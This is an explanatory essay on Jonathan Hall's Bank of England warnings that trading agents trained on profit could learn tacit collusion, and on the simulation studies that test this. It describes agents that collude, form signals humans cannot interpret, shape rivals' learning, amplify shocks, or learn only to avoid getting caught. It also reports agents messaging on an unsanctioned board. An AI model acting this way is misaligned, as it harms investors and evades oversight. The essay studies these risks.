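# Jonathan Hall on collusion among AI trading agents that nobody told to collude

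## Hall's claim and how he came to make it

Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts on them. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter Business School, argued that trading programs built on neural networks could learn to collude without being told to. An instruction to maximise profit would be enough, because traders who meet day after day can often earn more by holding back than by competing. He returned to the subject in November 2026, by which time many financial firms were running AI agents of some kind, though few gave them much freedom.

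Hall was a trader before he joined the committee in September 2020. Reuters describes him as a former fund manager and Goldman Sachs partner. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and the banker Daniel Pinto will succeed him. The committee was set up in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Twice a year it publishes its view of the risks, most recently in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). In *Financial Stability And Growth*, Hall (2025) explained its mandate as a balance between efficiency and resilience, and he has drawn on the same two ideas when talking about AI. He considers a financial system stable if it absorbs shocks from outside and unstable if it amplifies them.

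### Reinforcement learning, tacit collusion and liquidity

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, usually called an agent, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. For a trading agent the obvious reward is profit. The designers write the reward, and the agent learns its strategy in training. What it learns is usually stored in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. The network turns inputs, such as recent prices, into an output, such as an order to buy. Networks with many layers are called "deep", and even their makers find it hard to say why a given input produces a given output.

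Tacit collusion means that rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. For example, two petrol stations on one road may both keep prices high because each owner expects the other to match any price cut. In trading, suppose two funds each work out that a share priced at £100 is worth £105. If both buy as fast as they can, the price jumps to nearly £105 and they earn little. If both buy slowly, the price rises gradually and each fund can buy many shares cheaply. Either fund could earn more today by buying faster than the other. If both still hold back, without having communicated, they are tacitly colluding. This harms the people who sold too cheaply and anyone who relied on the price to learn what the share was worth.

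Liquidity is the ease with which someone can buy or sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. A pension fund that needs cash the same day depends on it. When traders withdraw from the market or charge more for taking the other side of a trade, each sale pushes the price down further, and a modest shock can become a large one. This risk is why a committee on financial stability considers a question about traders' profits.

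### The market as an information processor

In a speech in Exeter, Hall asked whether neural networks could become what he calls deep trading agents, which select and execute trading strategies, and how such agents would affect market stability. He answered yes to the first question, at least in theory, and spent most of the speech on the second.

Hall starts from the view that a market is a machine for processing information. Traders act on news, data and rumour, and their trading produces prices at which people can deal. People use those prices to pass financial risk to one another and to make decisions in the rest of the economy. Hall calls a price "fair" if it reflects all the available information. Each trader seeks a return rather than fair prices, but the efficient market hypothesis holds that fair prices emerge from their self-interest anyway.

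Hall thinks market prices only roughly match fair value. Traders miss some information or give it too little weight, and a "value trader" makes money by finding what they missed. Traders also work under constraints such as risk limits, narrow mandates and rules that force them to sell after a loss, so supply and demand can push a price away from fair value for a long time. A "flow-analysis trader" makes money by predicting those movements. This can push prices further from fair value, because a flow-analysis trader who expects more forced selling will sell an asset even if it is already cheap. Hall admits that real traders mix the two styles.

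Hall also draws on an old worry from AI safety, which he illustrates with the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system that is told to maximise a paperclip factory's output and turns the whole universe into paperclips. The instruction was a proxy for what the factory's owner wanted, but the system pursued it so hard that the result was no longer what the owner wanted. In markets, traders' returns are the proxy for the stable, efficient market that the public wants. Hall's argument about collusion depends on the difference between the two.

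### Val and the memory of 1998

"Val" is Hall's name for a deep agent that trades on fundamental value. Its owners would train it on past prices and all the readable financial data they could find, until it effectively simulated the market. Then they would add limits on risk and losses, and perhaps tune it with human feedback, in which an evaluator repeatedly picks the better of two outputs. People use human feedback because they cannot write down the reward they have in mind, and the drawback, in Hall's view, is that nobody knows the resulting reward function.

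If Val outperforms human traders, capital moves to Val and the humans leave. Hall has already seen this happen once. Early in his career, he would prepare several possible trades before US employment figures came out, then race to execute the right one, a method no sensible person now expects to make money from.

Hall grants that Val should make prices more accurate, but he has doubts about resilience. In 2014 researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that no human could see the difference, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon with great confidence. A tiny change in market prices might flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way, and a human watching would struggle to tell whether the change was a mistake or an insight.

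He also fears crowding. As more money follows one strategy, returns shrink, and traders borrow more to keep them up. He is recalling his own early career. Banks and funds hired him during the mid-1990s boom for mathematical traders, when he was a physicist with no financial experience. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, was widely envied at the time. A senior trader told him, half joking, "The more you do, the more you make." The Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998 then brought the fund close to collapse, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

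Hall expects many Vals to herd. Once firms converge on the best set-up and the models can take in all the available data, nobody has a financial reason to back a different model. Today's markets are varied partly because no one can read everything and different people miss different things. Hall offers the herding prediction as an intuition. He concedes that a population of networks might be as varied as the humans it replaced, and that the first wave of new models may even add variety.

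Copies of Val would sell at the same moment without colluding, because they process the same data in the same way. Each would get a worse price because the others were selling too.

### Flo, and why Hall expects collusion

Most human traders put much of their effort into predicting what other traders will do. Hall calls the machine version "Flo". Its precursors include high-frequency trading algorithms, some of which read the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell) or send out small orders to see how the market responds. Others trade against a large institution at first, then quickly close those positions and take new ones on the institution's side, a practice known as back-running. Historically, none of these methods relied on deep learning.

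Flo's training sets it apart. Hall imagines Flo learning by reinforcement in a market where other agents are also active and learning. Those agents respond to what Flo does, so the market is no longer a fixed object to predict, and their responses in turn affect the weights of Flo's network.

He thinks collusion follows easily from there. Flo and its rivals have much the same incentives and interact repeatedly. A standard result in game theory is that the most profitable strategy in a repeated game is often to cooperate until another player gives cause to stop. An agent that is good enough at maximising profit should therefore end up cooperating. Hall says that Flo and similar agents "naturally exhibit collusive behaviour", and adds that this has nothing to do with immorality. If he is right, an inspector could read all of the agent's objectives and find only an instruction to make money.

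Game theory shows that cooperation can hold among players who care enough about the future, but not that a learning program will "naturally" arrive at it. For that step Hall pointed to a simulation study by the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which AI speculators earned, in some environments, almost as much as a full cartel would. Even by his own summary, game theory explains only part of that result, because in noisy markets the agents had just learned to trade too cautiously, which requires no understanding of the game. Hall raised the matter as a member of the FPC because the study found that under collusion, prices were less informative and liquidity fell.

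Hall then treats collusion as a form of emergent communication. Agents that train together can develop their own signals, which humans generally cannot interpret, so the resulting behavior is hard to monitor or control. Tacit collusion fits this category only loosely, because by definition it needs no messages. But trades are visible in a market, at least through their effect on prices, so a burst of aggressive selling can warn a rival, and a compliance officer looking for messages would find only orders.

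Hall also thinks the problem is hard to contain because of opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to change what other agents learn. Suppose that every time a rival trades aggressively, Flo responds in a way that costs the rival money. The rival then learns, through its own training, to trade less aggressively. Hall compares this to how social norms or social media algorithms shift what people value.

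He also suggests that such contact can alter the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. Opponent shaping doesn't require this, since the designer usually fixes the reward and only the learned strategy changes. The practical worry remains even if the reward is fixed, because a firm could test Flo, find it harmless, let it keep learning in a market full of other learners, and some months later own an agent that trades quite differently.

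Flo poses another danger, which doesn't involve cooperation. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo may profit from one. If so, training could favour behaviour that makes such shifts larger or more likely, and at the extreme Flo would have an incentive to amplify any shock. Nobody would notice this on an ordinary day. Colluding agents earn their extra profit by jointly holding back, whereas an agent with a big enough position could amplify a shock alone by trading more aggressively. Hall says human traders already face this temptation, and rules against market abuse exist to deal with it.

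### What he did not claim

Hall described the analysis as an extended thought experiment and said he was not predicting that these risks would arise. The views were his own, not necessarily those of the FPC, the Bank or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets. He was talking about agents that firms might build one day, and said he saw none like them in the market at the time.

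The evidence he cited supports him on that. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, had surveyed proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. It found that they used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple statistical forms such as linear and logistic regression, applied to things like order book size and recent volatility. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning was promising for the future. As Hall understood it, firms used deep learning to look for trading signals, which they then fed into older, more predictable algorithms. He thought they were right to be cautious and attributed their caution to self-interest, since a firm has its own reasons to avoid a trading program that behaves unpredictably.

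### From 2024 to 2026

On 15 October 2025 Hall gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Bank. The financial reporter Les Commons wrote in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in markets. The article lists herding and closer links between key sectors, such as trading in gilts (UK government bonds), as potential risks, but does not list collusion. Hall told the MPs that the job for now was to monitor, which included asking whether the Bank had missed something. His 2024 speech was about agents that did not yet exist, so this evidence should not be read as a retreat from it.

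Hall has also called finance a testing ground for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The remark fits the Exeter speech, in which he wanted firms to test whether a trading agent valued compliance itself or had only learned not to get caught.

The Bank of England lists a later speech by Hall, *Principals and Agents*, dated 11 November 2026, at a Deutsche Bank workshop on quantitative finance. The next day, Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, summarised Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. This warning is broadly the same as the one he gave using Flo.

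In June 2026 Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra that AI was rapidly reshaping finance. The speech, *Agents of change*, covered the effects of AI agents on markets, payments and cyber risk. The Bank went further in its November report, saying that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Hall had raised that kind of problem in his own name in 2024, and by late 2026 the whole committee was raising it. However, the committee's summary ties the incidents to cyber and operational risk and to the financial system's growing dependence on shared technology, and does not mention collusion.

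Financial firms were also adopting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from research that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. About 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% reported "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover agents used for any purpose, so they are weak evidence of how many agents trade. The FPC still judged the use of such agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

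In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) found that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Hall's deep trading agent therefore remains mostly hypothetical, and the Bank is studying it in simulated markets. AI agents act as portfolio managers in these simulations, which are part of Project Logos, a project the Bank runs with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements.

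## How learning agents can reach collusion without being told to

Suppose two dealers quote prices for the same bond, round after round. Each buys at one price, sells at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. If both quote wide spreads, each earns 10 per round. If both quote tight spreads, each earns 6. If only one quotes a tight spread, that dealer takes most of the customers and earns 15, while the other earns 2.

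In a single round, a tight quote earns a dealer more whether the other dealer quotes wide (15 rather than 10) or tight (6 rather than 2), so both quote tight and earn 6. In a game with no known end, a dealer can base each quote on what the rival did in the previous round. How much that matters depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1. A pound earned next round is worth d pounds now.

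Say each dealer quotes wide until the other undercuts, and then quotes tight for ever. Staying wide earns 10 every round, which is worth 10/(1−d) in total. Undercutting earns 15 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth 15 + 6d/(1−d). Staying wide therefore pays when

10/(1−d) ≥ 15 + 6d/(1−d).

Multiplying both sides by (1−d) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, so d must be at least 5/9.

Hall cites a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move. Against it, a dealer can undercut once, gain 5, accept one bad round at 2 instead of 10, and then go back to earning 10. Undercutting is unprofitable only if 8d is at least 5, so the discount factor d must be at least 5/8. Hall's footnote says that cooperation is the better strategy "unless the discount factor is very high". This reverses the standard usage, in which cooperation fails when the factor is low. He may have been thinking of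 the discount rate, which is high when people care little about the future.

Quoting tight forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the dealers are, because a dealer who quotes wide against a tight rival earns 2 instead of 6. Since the theory allows both outcomes, researchers have run experiments to see which one learning programs reach.

### Learning to hold back by trial and error

Most experiments on this question use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round the agent corrects one entry:

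Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + d·max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the profit the agent just earned, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest entry in the new state's row. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks at random to find out what other actions earn. Designers typically make this exploration rarer as training goes on.

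In an example with d = 0.9 and α = 0.1, both dealers quoted wide last round. The agent's table row for that state has 100 for a tight quote and 99 for a wide one, so the agent undercuts and earns 15. It is now in the state "I quoted tight, my rival quoted wide". In the past, the rival usually answered an undercut with a tight quote, so the best entry in this new row is 70. The corrected estimate for undercutting is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (15 + 0.9 × 70) = 97.8. Although the undercut earned the largest profit available in the game, its estimate fell below the 99 for staying wide. The next time both dealers have quoted wide, the agent will quote wide again unless it is exploring.

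This works because the state includes the last round's quotes. An agent that remembers them can quote tight after an undercut and wide otherwise. An agent with no memory has a single row, so it can't react to its rival's quotes or punish an undercut. However, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes experiments in which agents with too little memory to encode a threat still reached high prices, though only when their ability to explore was limited.

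### The 2020 pricing experiment

Researchers usually report results as a collusion index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If the two dealers earned 9 each on average, it would be (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75.

Later researchers keep returning to an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a Q-learning program set each firm's price. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round, so it had 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and generally ended a session once neither program's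 strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning and exploration settings they tried. It was 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely, and fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone would not show collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues made one program charge the price that would earn it the most in a single round, then let both programs carry on. The rival cut its price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, close to the competitive price of roughly 1.47. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut lost more than it gained.

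Patience and memory mattered, as the theory predicts. With d at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse grid of prices could account for about 0.12 of that 0.16. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. The index fell again when d was very close to 1, because Q-learning works badly at such values. Hall's footnote is therefore right about these programs, but for a reason unrelated to incentives.

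### Punishment or poor exploration

Later theory gives some support to the idea that learners can reach high prices without help. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners' high prices persist, as well as a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. The dispute is mostly about what keeps prices high.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms operating batteries and found that the algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They showed that imperfect exploration could be the cause, since an agent that stops experimenting too early may never learn that undercutting is profitable. In that case a better algorithm should be able to exploit the agent's mistake, and Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms did exploit the seemingly collusive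 ones. They argue that technical progress might sometimes solve the problem. Calvano and colleagues had made a related argument in their own defence, that firms would soon drop programs that were grossly bad at making money, so high prices caused by such failures would hardly concern competition authorities.

In 2023, Calvano and his co-authors distinguished genuine collusion, which rests on reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to learn that undercutting would be profitable. They classed their own result as genuine because the algorithms responded to undercuts and colluded less when they put less weight on future profits.

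Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that reading more stringently. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same simulated market, switched learning off, and first confirmed the original finding that a one-round undercut provoked a price cut and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level instead, and the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs.

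That alone isn't conclusive, because a punishment rule could treat any departure from the usual price as a breach. But in about nine pairs out of ten, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen nearly the same pattern in 92% of sessions, and took it to mean that their programs had learned to restart cooperation.

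Two other results are harder to reconcile with learned punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their agents with a hand-written program that cooperated until it was undercut, then punished for ever. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut it, and they never got cooperation back. The researchers also calculated the best strategy against each agent's partner and found that it would have earned 17.5% more on average than the agent did. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss from imperfect play at only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two figures are compatible, because the smaller one covers a single changed price followed by a return to the old strategy. A longer, well-planned deviation was profitable, but the agents had never tried it. When the researchers trained five pairs to the original study's stricter stopping rule, the best strategy still earned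 10.4% more.

This fits poorly with Hall's argument, because he expects agents that are good enough at maximising profit to end up cooperating, but in this market a better maximiser would have broken the arrangement. The evidence is limited, though, because the 17.5% assumes a partner that never adapts and an opponent that knows the partner's whole strategy. Prices were also high in either case, and customers pay them whether or not a threat is involved. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work treats collusion as a narrower case of anti-competitive pricing, in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. It adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially widespread in real pricing.

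### How long it takes

At a mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. If firms changed prices every hour, that would take 97 years. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, but the time scale is still a serious objection to applying the result to shops and petrol stations.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tried a more modern method called soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how much each price will earn and another chooses the price. It learns faster than Q-learning, which updates one table entry at a time, because each observation also shifts the estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs of agents reached collusive prices in about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly price changes.

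The collusion was weaker, however. Across 100 runs the average index was about 0.30, less than the 0.40 that firms would get by choosing prices at random. A one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. That figure is hard to interpret, because it was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little collusion to protect.

The price paths are better evidence. In the runs where undercutting did not pay, the rival punished it for one round, then both agents gradually raised their prices, each matching the other. When Frick repeated the undercut for five rounds, 83% of the unprofitable cases stayed unprofitable. Where undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. Some deep learning agents appear to learn real punishment, though not reliably.

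Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method. Its agents passed an index of 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, but they charged high prices whatever the rival did, so an undercutter could easily have exploited them.

Financial markets move much faster than shops. Calvano and colleagues pointed out that millions of interactions could take place in these markets in days or even hours, but warned that their model of supply and demand does not fit them. At one round per second, 850,000 rounds take about ten days. But an agent explores by making bad trades on purpose, and a firm would rather have it do that in a simulator than with the firm's own money.

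### Meeting a stranger

Training in a simulator creates a different obstacle to collusion. If two banks train their agents separately, the agents first interact in the market.

Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from different sessions. They turned off random exploration but let the programs keep learning. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then climbed back to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

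Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn ran a similar test, also with learning switched off. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices fell back to the competitive level on average because each agent had overfitted to its training partner, adapting to that rival's habits instead of learning a strategy that worked on others. Collusion still survived the change of partner when each agent could react only to its own last price, so a simpler design can make collusion more robust. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings, and their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

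In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied whether firms would choose agents that can rebuild collusion with rivals they had not trained with. Each simulated firm chose a type of pretrained agent and how quickly it would go on learning. The agents then played these unfamiliar rivals for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for pairs of choices from which neither firm would gain by switching.

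When both firms had a unit cost of 1, such choices produced an index of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Collusion declined when both had a cost of 0.8, because undercutting became more tempting. When one had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 even when one firm's costs were double the other's, but they gave both programs identical settings instead of letting each firm choose the settings that suited it.

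Collusion between separately trained trading agents depends a lot on whether they keep learning after deployment. In these experiments, freezing the agents removes most of the coordination, while further learning can bring it back, especially between similar firms. Real trading firms differ in their costs, data and models, which should make collusion harder. The evidence comes mainly from Q-learning tables, and Frick left rematching neural networks to future work.

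### Signals and opponent shaping

The agents in the pricing experiments had no way to send messages. Researchers have mostly demonstrated the emergent communication that Hall worries about in agents that shared a goal and could send messages. In a 2017 experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni, one neural network saw two pictures and sent a symbol to a second network, which had to pick the right picture. Both networks earned a reward when the second picked correctly, and they learned to use the symbols to do this.

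A market differs greatly from that experiment because rival traders have conflicting interests and can usually communicate only through their orders. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, but these agents belonged to one developer and were not market rivals.

For opponent shaping, Hall cites *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a 2017 paper by Jakob Foerster and colleagues. An ordinary learner looks for the strategy that earns the most against its rival's current strategy. Foerster's agent predicts how the rival will change its strategy at the next learning step, and looks for the strategy that will earn the most after that change. If x is the agent's strategy and y is the rival's, an ordinary learner adjusts x to increase its profit V(x, y). Foerster's agent adjusts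 x to increase V(x, y + Δy(x)), where Δy(x) is the rival's next update, which depends on x.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the dealers' game. Ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, the equivalent of quoting tight. Two shaping agents learned something close to tit-for-tat and mostly cooperated. The basic method needs the rival's internal parameters, which a competing bank would not share, but a version that estimated them from the rival's behaviour also had some success.

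Both dealers gain from tacit collusion, and neither has to try to influence how the other learns. A shaping agent could instead keep most of the profit for itself by training its rival to accept a poor deal, but only while the rival is still learning.

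## What simulated trading markets show

Traders on an exchange see prices but not one another's orders, and trades by people who know nothing about an asset also move its price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the study Hall cited, includes both complications, which the pricing experiments lacked. In its simulated market, Q-learning agents speculated and earned more than competing traders would. This happened whether prices contained little noise or a lot, but for different reasons, and only the agents' behaviour in the low-noise market resembles what Hall described.

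### The market

Each round brings a new asset that pays out when the round ends, like an option about to expire. In the main runs, two speculators know the payout in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. "Information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is below the average payout and sell when it is above, without considering why the price moved. Retail traders who follow charts and pension funds buying a hedge can both behave this way. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which. It sets the price mainly to keep its own leftover position small, and gives much less weight to keeping the price near the asset's likely payout.

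When there are many information-insensitive investors, the price moves almost in proportion to the combined orders. Suppose the asset is worth £6 more than average and every 1,000 units ordered raise the price by £1. Two competing speculators would each buy 2,000 units, raising the price by £4 and earning £4,000 each. If they colluded, each would buy 1,500 units, the price would rise by only £3, and each would earn £4,500. But if one sticks to 1,500, the other can earn about £5,060 by buying 2,250, leaving the first with only £3,375. The speculators face the same dilemma as the dealers, and they gain little by colluding, since even a perfect cartel earns only an eighth more than competitors do.

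Before ordering, each agent sees the current payout and the previous round's payout and price, but never its rival's order. Its table has 46,500 entries, one for each combination of what it can observe and the 15 order sizes it can choose. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million rounds. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, that would take from nearly eight months to nearly 1,600 years.

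The 15 order sizes run from slightly below the cartel's quantity to slightly above the competitive one. Two agents picking from them at random would score nearly 0.7 on the collusion index, by the arithmetic of the £6 example. A high score is therefore weak evidence of collusion by itself, and the tests of how agents react to one another matter more.

### Price triggers in a quiet market

With little noise, the index was about 0.75, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level. To find out what kept profits that high, Dou and colleagues added unexpected noise orders to the market after training, in the direction that hurt the speculators. A shock equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect. After shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount each time. A weaker burst of aggressive trading followed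 one round later.

This is what we would expect from a price-trigger strategy. The agents can't tell a rival's large order from a random one, so they react to any large enough price move, even if no agent has deviated. When the researchers forced one agent to trade too much for a single round, it gained at its rival's expense. Then both agents traded aggressively and lost money.

The agents learn this without any concept of a rival. Early in training, both agents order at random, and large orders earn the most. As exploration fades, both place large orders, prices move sharply, and the table entries for large orders fall. In states where the last price move was moderate, those entries eventually fall below the entries for small orders. Both agents then order less, which keeps price moves moderate, so the same state recurs. After a sharp price move, large orders still have the highest entry,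 so both agents trade aggressively, which acts as a punishment even though neither agent represents it as one.

The best evidence comes from a simple change to the design. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the agents, the same learners had no way to monitor each other, so they competed and the index fell to zero.

This result has two limitations. First, the researchers call the outcome approximately an equilibrium because they tested small changes of strategy and found none that were profitable. Such a test would miss long, well-planned deviations, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found were the profitable ones in the pricing game. Second, noise orders were typically only about a thousandth of the size of one speculator's order, and price-trigger collusion weakened and then disappeared as noise increased.

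Collusion through price triggers also failed when there were few information-insensitive investors, however little noise there was. The market maker then focuses on working out what the speculators know, so they have to trade cautiously to hide it. As a result, prices reveal too little about anyone's orders for a trigger to work. In a July 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues pointed out the paradox that this kind of collusion needs informative prices but makes prices less informative.

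### Over-pruning in a noisy market

In the noisy version, noise orders are about as large as a speculator's own, so a speculator can infer little from the last price about what a rival did. In theory, even fully rational traders could not sustain collusion with price triggers under these conditions. The agents still earned more than the competitive profit, because of what the study calls over-pruning bias.

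Suppose a large order is really worth 100 and a small one 98. In a few unlucky rounds, noise traders happen to buy alongside the agent, which raises the price it pays, and its estimate for the large order drops to 95. It switches to small orders and, since it now rarely explores, may never correct that estimate. If good luck instead raises the estimate to 105, the agent keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back towards 100. This asymmetry affects large orders most because the gain or loss from noise grows with the size of the order. Both agents end up trading too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution.

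When Dou and colleagues forced one agent in the noisy market to over-trade, it gained and its rival lost, but the rival did not punish it. Both went back to their usual orders in the next round. Making the agents more patient, by raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, increased collusion in the quiet market, as theory predicts, but barely changed profits in the noisy one. Adding noise weakened price triggers but strengthened over-pruning, so profits were highest when noise was either very low or very high.

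The bias depends heavily on the learning rate, α, because agents with a higher α give recent luck more weight. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues varied the learning rates of paired agents in the noisy market. Two agents with α at 0.1 scored about 0.8 each, while two with α at 0.001 scored about 0.2 each. When one agent of each kind was paired, the one with the lower α scored about 1.2, more than an equal share of the cartel profit, and the other scored only about 0.1.

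With those numbers, the choice of software is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with the better learner whatever its rival uses, but if both firms upgrade, most of the extra profit disappears. The researchers respond that firms may avoid this race. When the agents also learned their own forgetting rates, they could settle on crude learning, which was better for them collectively. But real firms would have to keep passing up a profitable upgrade, and trading firms compete hard on technology.

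In their July 2024 draft, released two months after Hall's speech, Dou and colleagues called the mechanism "self-confirming bias" and said it produced collusion provided the speculators used "equally naive algorithms". In the July 2025 version, they instead call over-pruning a generic feature of reinforcement learning that persists even in sophisticated settings. The March figures fit the older wording better.

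### What it does to prices, and who pays

In the £6 example, competition moves the price two thirds of the way from the average payout to the true one, while a cartel moves it only halfway. Dou and colleagues measured price informativeness by how much the speculators' orders varied relative to noise orders. They measured liquidity by how little of an extra noise order ended up with the market maker, and mispricing by how far the average price was from the payout. Stronger collusion worsened all three under both mechanisms. As the number of speculators rose towards nine, collusion generally weakened and prices improved.

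In the quiet market each speculator earned about 54 per round, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 in total. In the noisy market the speculators earned about the same, with 88 coming from those investors and 20 from noise traders. When the researchers raised noise further, the information-insensitive investors gained about 16, and noise traders lost about 125.

These totals overstate the damage from collusion, because informed traders profit from uninformed ones even when the informed traders compete with each other. According to the model's formulas, each speculator earns about 49 under competition and about 55 in a cartel. Collusion therefore accounts for only about a tenth of what the other traders lost.

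### Whether this is collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion", which he counted 322 times, including variants, in 44 pages. He wrote that colluding means having a secret agreement and connotes wrongdoing, yet the paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and explicitly set aside intent, which legal definitions usually emphasise. By this definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating from the group's behaviour. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" this way, so Brown's complaint about agreements is mostly about vocabulary.

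His title makes the stronger claim that the behaviour is ordinary. Traders with private information do hold back in ordinary markets, because a large order reveals what they know, but the competitive benchmark already allows for this. In the £6 example, the competing speculators stop buying while the asset is still £2 too cheap. The study counts only restraint beyond that point, and in the quiet market the agents maintain it by reacting to suspected deviations, which goes beyond normal caution.

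Brown's objection works much better against over-pruning. Dou and colleagues concede that it "may not count as collusion" in Calvano and colleagues' terms, but they keep the word because the effects on profits and prices are largely the same. "Shared error" would be a better name, because neither agent holds back for fear of the other's response, and either could earn more by learning better. The distinction also affects the remedy, because the researchers warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity might prevent price triggers while making over-pruning worse.

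### How far the agents are from Hall's

Hall's Flo is a deep network that predicts what other traders will do, whereas the study's agents are lookup tables. Hao Yang, an economist who discussed the paper at a workshop on AI in finance, stressed that Q-learners have no model of their opponent and can't reason strategically. He found it mysterious that they behaved much as economic theory predicts for rational traders. He also welcomed this, because policies based on that theory should remain largely valid.

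These results support Hall's argument only in part. If simple tables can learn price triggers, collusion doesn't require the sophistication he gave Flo, and firms might encounter it earlier than he suggested. Giving the agents longer histories of prices or order flows strengthened price-trigger collusion, as Hall would expect. In noisy markets, however, better learning reduced the excess profit. His claim that a good enough profit-maximiser will end up cooperating is supported only where prices reveal a lot about rivals' orders. Dou and colleagues leave a full test with deep learning and realistic market data to future work.

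Yang also asked whether anyone would train a trading algorithm for so long, whether there would be enough data, and what would happen when market conditions changed between episodes. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. That addresses the concern about long training, but not changing market conditions or rivals whose algorithms were not in the simulator.

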